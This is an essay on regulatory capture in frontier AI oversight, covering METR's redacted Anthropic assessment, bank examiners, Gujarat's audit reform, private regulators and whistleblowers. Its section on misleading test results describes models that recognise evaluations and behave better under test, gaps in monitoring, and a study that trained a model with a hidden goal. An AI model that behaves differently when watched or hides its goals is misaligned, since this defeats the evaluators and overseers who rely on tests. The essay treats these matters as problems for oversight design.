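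Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, and it may have reached that view without METR. Even so, an outsider who had read the private version had given anyone relying on the August report good reason to think it understated the acceleration.

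METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier risk report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have criticized the survey.

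### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

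This reason is serious because publishing Anthropic's methods for speeding up research would make the race more dangerous if a rival could copy them. But the methods are also worth a great deal of money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to make the same redactions. Nobody outside the company can tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone.

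METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

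Someone with legal authority could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Sending the full version to a committee of the company's board, as Transluce will do at OpenAI, gives more people a chance to spot a mistake but keeps the evidence inside the company.

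METR started this work two months before Anthropic announced the October arrangement, and it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The redactions may therefore be a poor guide to how the newer terms will work. If Anthropic applies those terms as narrowly as it has promised, METR's next assessment should contain much more of the evidence.

### The comparison with bank examiners

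Dario Amodei defended the idea of embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A bank cannot send these supervisors away or lawfully hide its records from them, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to. In this respect, the comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is. But METR can publish its criticism, while US bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

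Resident examiners have a mixed record even when they have legal powers. Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed teams inside the large Wall Street banks it supervised. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later published, described examiners who were afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks. Their managers looked for consensus, which slowed decisions and weakened criticism. One person told Beim's team that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

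The Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to soften this finding, and the Fed fired her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one excerpt, after Fed staff had questioned Goldman about a deal, one of Segarra's colleagues worried that they might discourage the bank from telling them about such things in future.

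The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and had dismissed Segarra only because of her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the law she relied on did not cover a dispute over advisory guidance, so the court never decided whose account was right. Beim's findings are stronger evidence than her case because they came from many people and the Fed itself had asked for them. The findings fit what Kwak calls cultural capture.

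The colleague's worry applies even more to METR. An examiner who annoys a bank may get slower answers, while METR could lose its access altogether. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such conflicts would probably require METR to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

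Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because it is too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He is right about the authority, but he wrote in September, before METR showed publicly that Anthropic's August report had probably understated the company's progress. METR's funding also gives it some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing Anthropic's cooperation, even if its work would suffer.

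None of this is regulatory capture yet, because METR makes no policy and no law depends on its findings. That could change if Congress passes a bill that relies on outside evaluators.

### How a good test result can mislead

An honest evaluator with full access can still miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will cause serious harm about 100 times a day. After 1,000 clean tests, the evaluator can be reasonably confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3 in 1,000, which is little reassurance if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

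More tests may not solve that problem, because models don't always behave the same way in tests as in real use. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only one of every 10,000 tests.

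| Number of tests | Chance of seeing any misbehavior, if the model never recognizes a test | Chance if it recognizes 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

With a million tests, the evaluator would almost certainly see some misbehavior and could estimate its rate precisely, but the measured rate would still be ten times too low. Hiring a second evaluator would hardly help if the model recognized both sets of tests.

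Working inside the company partly solves this problem, because an evaluator can examine what models did when employees used them for ordinary work. Apollo Research plans to do this at OpenAI. It will also check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers. But someone has to find the bad behavior in a huge number of records, and the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggest that some of it could be missed.

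An accurate finding can also give false assurance when people apply it to a model it doesn't cover. METR judged that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but published that judgment on November 5. If METR is right that the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models improved as much in those four months as they once would have in about eight.

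## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

METR takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, but most evaluators will need one, and both rival federal texts would let developers choose which evaluator to pay. Reformers have proposed many ways to protect evaluations and regulators from the industry's influence. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf criticizes several of these proposals as insufficient or underdeveloped. Most of the proposals rest on theory or on cases that lack a comparison. The main exception is a reform of pollution audits in India, which economists tested in a randomized experiment.

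### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. A report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

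In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test reformed audits. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for the reform. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover an honest audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned a bonus, and the least accurate quarter took a pay cut.

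Toward the end, the colleges also rechecked factories that still had ordinary audits. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% of the factories were over it. Many of the false readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
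|---|---|---|
| Typical fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the terms of the job mattered more than the auditors' character.

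The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Part of the estimated reduction depends on a few very dirty factories with ordinary audits. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

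The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which one had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the reforms probably work best together. An auditor on a flat fee could still take a secret payment from the factory if no one rechecked the work, and even with rechecks, auditors would have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

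### What would carry over to AI

The Gujarat reform deals with false assurance, and it removed the same conflict of interest that an AI evaluator has when the developer can hire someone else next year. A fifth of readings in Gujarat were rechecked, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance that at least one would be rechecked. At that rate, an AI evaluator who hid a single bad result would have only a 20% chance of a recheck. But the reform would be easier to apply to AI in one respect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of factories in Gujarat, and a government could afford to repeat part of every evaluation.

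Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company works. The government could assign them for several years at a time, but then a bad match would also last for years. Developers would have a strong interest in which evaluators the government admitted to the pool, how much it paid them and what it let them examine. They might lobby the office that ran the pool instead of pressuring the evaluators.

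The biggest difference from AI evaluation is that the colleges could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. No standard instrument shows whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a second evaluator may miss the same problem as the first. One solution is to plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A government could use such exercises to decide which evaluators to license and how much to pay them, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

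Honest audits also need a regulator that acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories. Accurate reports would probably have had much less effect if the factories had known that the regulator would not penalize them.

### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would give private bodies a much larger role. The government would set a goal, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators would compete for customers and decide how to reach the goal, perhaps with their own AI tools. The plan, first published in 2019, is meant to combine industry's technical skill with goals set by elected governments. Jack Clark is a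 founder of Anthropic, which the plan would regulate.

If Hadfield and Clark's plan for private regulators worked, it could reduce false assurance by producing better tests. It could also lower barriers to entry, because a private regulator could specialize in small companies or unusual designs. But competition from Fitch seems to have made credit ratings worse, and AI companies would choose and pay their regulators, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent a similar decline by checking the private regulators' results.

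That check would work much better for fraud or car crashes than for catastrophes. Suppose the clients of one private regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of another have a 0.1% chance. The first group has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the second a 99% chance. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean decade about which regulator was better. It would have to judge them by near misses and planted flaws instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation.

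*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents the same idea alongside registers of frontier models and of AI agents. A register is a more modest safeguard, but there is less to capture because officials do not have to decide whether anything is safe. The government could also use it to learn which models exist without relying on a private regulator.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators are a partial version of a regulatory market. Ball proposes a voluntary market, in which a developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the government could revoke that body's license, and all its clients would immediately lose their protection.

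This threat works only if companies believe it. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $30 million a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that another client of that body causes serious harm. If the government then revoked the body's license, the developer would lose its protection, which would cost it $1 billion. If the government always revoked the license in such cases, the expected cost would be $50 million a year, and the developer would do better to go elsewhere. If it did so only half the time, the expected cost would be $25 million a year, and the developer would stay.

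A government might well hesitate to expose several leading AI companies to lawsuits over the failure of one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large auditors remained. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial. If the government could suspend a license for one client at a time, the threat would be smaller but more believable.

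### A seat for public-interest groups

An evaluator's accurate report may have no effect if the industry has captured the regulator. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, observes that companies and regulators cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and the regulator has some discretion, but that these conditions also make capture easier. It proposes adding a public-interest group that would see everything the regulator saw, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A regulator that ignored a violation would then have to expect the group to expose it.

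Letting someone other than the regulator enforce the rules mainly helps against the entrenchment of unsafe companies, because that party can act when the regulator will not. The case for it is largely theoretical, though similar arrangements exist. Many countries let workers elect safety representatives with legal powers, and Texas has a public office that represents consumers before its insurance regulator. Wei and colleagues recommend programs of this kind for AI. One of their interviewees thought that access mattered most before anyone had drafted a law, since the first draft determines so much of what follows.

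Companies can also capture the group by funding it or befriending its staff. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role, so that a group that grew too comfortable with the companies could lose it. Such competition would be harder in AI safety, where many organizations share donors, offices and friends with the developers. Secrecy is also a problem, because a group cannot safely show all its members how a model could help make a biological weapon. A few people with security clearance would have to speak for the rest. More participation also takes time, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback when the technology is changing quickly.

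### Independence and expertise

A regulator whose staff can run their own tests does not have to rely on claims from developers or evaluators. Wei and colleagues call for more technical staff in government and civil society, public computing resources, and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops US technical standards. They also call for independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. One former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared arguing with them to disputing military strategy using the military's own statistics.

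Expertise helps most against false assurance, but it doesn't always prevent it. The FDA had its own scientists when it approved OxyContin's label. Technical staff can also bring in the industry's assumptions, especially if companies pay for their posts, as some have done in Congress. The same former staffer said that more technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulations. That could mean the staff know which rules would fail, or that they now think like the companies.

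The more a regulator avoids people from the industry, the less it may understand the systems it regulates. Ball suggests three compromises for private regulators: requiring employees to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently left the industry from the board, and limiting by law the proportion of staff with industry experience. The limit on staff is probably the most useful against cultural capture, because the regulator can draw on former insiders' knowledge without them becoming the majority.

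*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes letting developers' technical staff join government-led groups that respond to reported dangers, but requiring them to step aside when a report concerns their own company. Because the industry is so small, the remaining industry members would often work for that company's competitors, which might gain from a harsh decision. Government and university members would therefore need to outnumber them.

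### Cooling-off periods and the revolving door

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a company they regulated until a set time after they leave office, often a year or two. It is meant to stop them from going easy on a future employer. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The additional patents were of lower quality.

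Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on accounting cases. Overall, those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had achieved tougher outcomes in their cases. Lawyers who win difficult cases have skills that those firms want. However, there were signs of leniency in some groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

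The findings may reflect how visible the two jobs are. Future employers can see an SEC lawyer's skill in court, while a patent examiner can do a favor that nobody else will notice. Reviews of AI models are likely to be closer to the examiner's work, because most of the evidence will be confidential. Publishing the reasons for each decision, with secrets removed, would give officials more chance to earn a reputation for rigor.

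A long cooling-off period would also make it harder to recruit regulators in AI than in most industries. A bank supervisor can move to one of thousands of banks, but someone who had regulated five frontier developers would be shut out of nearly all the best jobs in the field, and people who foresaw that might never join the government. A narrower ban could stop officials only from joining companies whose cases they had decided, and stop anyone who had recently left government from lobbying. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had gone to Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the senator's first forum on AI. A lobbying ban might have prevented that, though the episode doesn't prove that Microsoft gained anything.

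The ban also has to be enforced, and an academic told Wei and colleagues that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics offices don't know the field. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough by itself. One described dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. Many thought specific rules could do little about cultural capture, though hiring people with varied backgrounds and warning officials about it might help slightly.

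### Insulation and democratic control

Companies can put pressure on a regulator by lobbying the politicians who decide its budget each year. One remedy is a levy on developers, set by a legal formula and collected by the treasury, so that neither a company nor a budget committee could easily punish a strict decision. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders serve the same purpose. But these protections would also make it harder for voters to correct a regulator that the industry had captured.

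Ball tries to limit this danger by giving a few strong powers to the commission that licenses private regulators. It could investigate and could grant or revoke licenses, but it could not make broad rules. Some members would hold their seats because of their government jobs, and the president and Congress would appoint the others. This design would make the commission less likely to drift into unrelated political disputes. It would also leave private bodies to write the standards, including those that depend on how much danger the public should accept.

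Hadfield and Clark object to leaving such choices to industry, because weighing the benefits of AI against its risks is a question of values. Their division of labor is more convincing when applied to politicians and officials than in their plan for a market. Elected politicians could decide how much risk is acceptable, and officials legally protected from dismissal could judge whether a given model stays within that limit. Politicians who wanted a more lenient standard would then have to defend it in public instead of pressuring officials to approve a model. Legal protection has limits, though, as President Trump's firing of a nuclear commissioner showed.

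### Flexible rules and rules that expire

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares safety laws that state a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with laws that set a detailed rule, such as that developers must run a specific test. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but go out of date. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn.

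Detailed rules and broad principles both carry a risk of capture. A detailed rule can lock in what the leading companies already do, while a principle gives officials discretion, which companies can try to influence in private. The advice of Schuett and colleagues assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A regulator that has come to trust the company too much would do both badly, but its leniency would be harder to spot under a vague principle.

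Mehta borrows a compromise from banking. A public formula would suggest how strict the safeguards should be, and officials could depart from it only if they explained why. Some triggers would also work without anyone's decision, so a model that reached a dangerous score on an agreed test would immediately face tighter controls. One part of the formula estimates how much damage a model could do:

Potential damage = training computation × autonomy × reach

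Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A developer that persuaded officials to lower its reach score from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the total by 80%, much as German banks cut their capital requirements by lowering their estimates of default. Because the scores are relative, an existing model's score would also fall if a rival released a more autonomous model, even though the existing model had become no safer. Still, outsiders could see and criticize a change in a published score more easily than a promise made in a meeting. Mehta proposes to try the system first as a voluntary pilot, and some of the system's numbers are placeholders.

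Mehta would also have officials review the reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster route for new dangers. Some reformers go further and want rules to expire unless lawmakers renew them. This can remove a rule that protects old technology from safer competitors, but it also gives the industry a regular chance to bargain, as the FDA's fee law does for drug companies.

The effect of an expiration date depends mostly on who benefits if lawmakers do nothing. If a developer's safety duties are set to expire, companies that dislike them only have to delay the renewal, whereas companies that want to keep preemption or immunity from lawsuits past its end date have to justify renewing it. Congress could therefore put an end date on the protections an AI law gives companies, and keep the safety duties in force while requiring regular reviews of them.

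### More than one regulator

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the US government abolished its offshore drilling regulator, whose staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that three new agencies took over its work. This separated conflicting jobs, as the earlier breakup of nuclear agencies had. A different safeguard, overlapping regulators, gives two agencies the same job so that one can act if the other will not.

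If each of two agencies had a 30% chance of capture and the chances were independent, both would be captured 9% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same companies lobby and hire from both agencies. If the second agency had a 70% chance of capture whenever the first was captured, the figure would rise to 21%. Two agencies would still be safer than one, provided that companies had to satisfy both and could not choose their regulator, as American banks could.

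Overlap between agencies protects best against the entrenchment of an unsafe company, but it can make it harder for a safer competitor to enter. If two agencies must both approve a product, and each independently rejects 10% of safe products by mistake, together they will reject 19%. Each may also do less work because it assumes the other is checking. Companies can then point to the duplication, which is a real burden, and ask for preemption. Letting a second agency reopen a decision when it has evidence of a serious danger would be less burdensome than requiring both to approve every model.

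### Whistleblowers

It took a whistleblower to expose the false earthquake data at Hamaoka. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed more of the frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 than auditors or the SEC did. Employees came forward much more often in industries such as health care, where the law can reward them for reporting fraud against the government with a share of the money recovered.

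Whistleblowers are therefore one of the better-supported safeguards against false assurance, and they can also expose a regulator that ignores a danger. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, but this protection covers only those whose jobs involve such risks, and the law offers no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. At those rates, someone whose report led to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would receive at most $300,000, which is little to an employee who owns millions of dollars in the company's shares.

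Companies can weaken whistleblowing as a safeguard through private contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. A law can make such terms unenforceable and let employees report to the government without warning the company first. It also has to keep their names confidential.

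### Lawsuits after certification

If a captured regulator certifies a dangerous model, people harmed by the model may still be able to sue its developer. The risk of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to do more than the certificate requires, and a trial can reveal documents that the regulator never saw. But this safeguard fails if courts treat the certificate as proof of reasonable care, much as Japanese courts deferred to official approvals of nuclear plants.

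Ball has serious objections to relying on lawsuits. Nobody sues a phone company because a criminal used its network, and AI may have even more uses than a telephone. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the most careless one. Juries without technical knowledge would set the standards, and their awards can differ greatly for similar injuries. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive about half of the money, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

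These are good reasons to limit liability for ordinary misuse, but they are weaker for catastrophes, where the public most needs developers to go beyond the minimum. Under Metcalf's definition, which is based on unjust enrichment, a liability shield could itself be a form of capture, because it is worth a great deal to a developer even if the certification behind it doesn't improve safety.

Ball would keep some liability. The shield would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or a model that escaped during the developer's own internal use. He also suggests that full protection could be limited to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in damage. Above that, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

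This last version is the best for catastrophic risk. A certificate would still be worth having, but a developer that knew its evaluator had missed something could not use it as a defense. If the damage exceeded what the company could pay, compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference. It would also give insurers a reason to carry out their own inspections of developers, although they would have very little loss history on which to base premiums.
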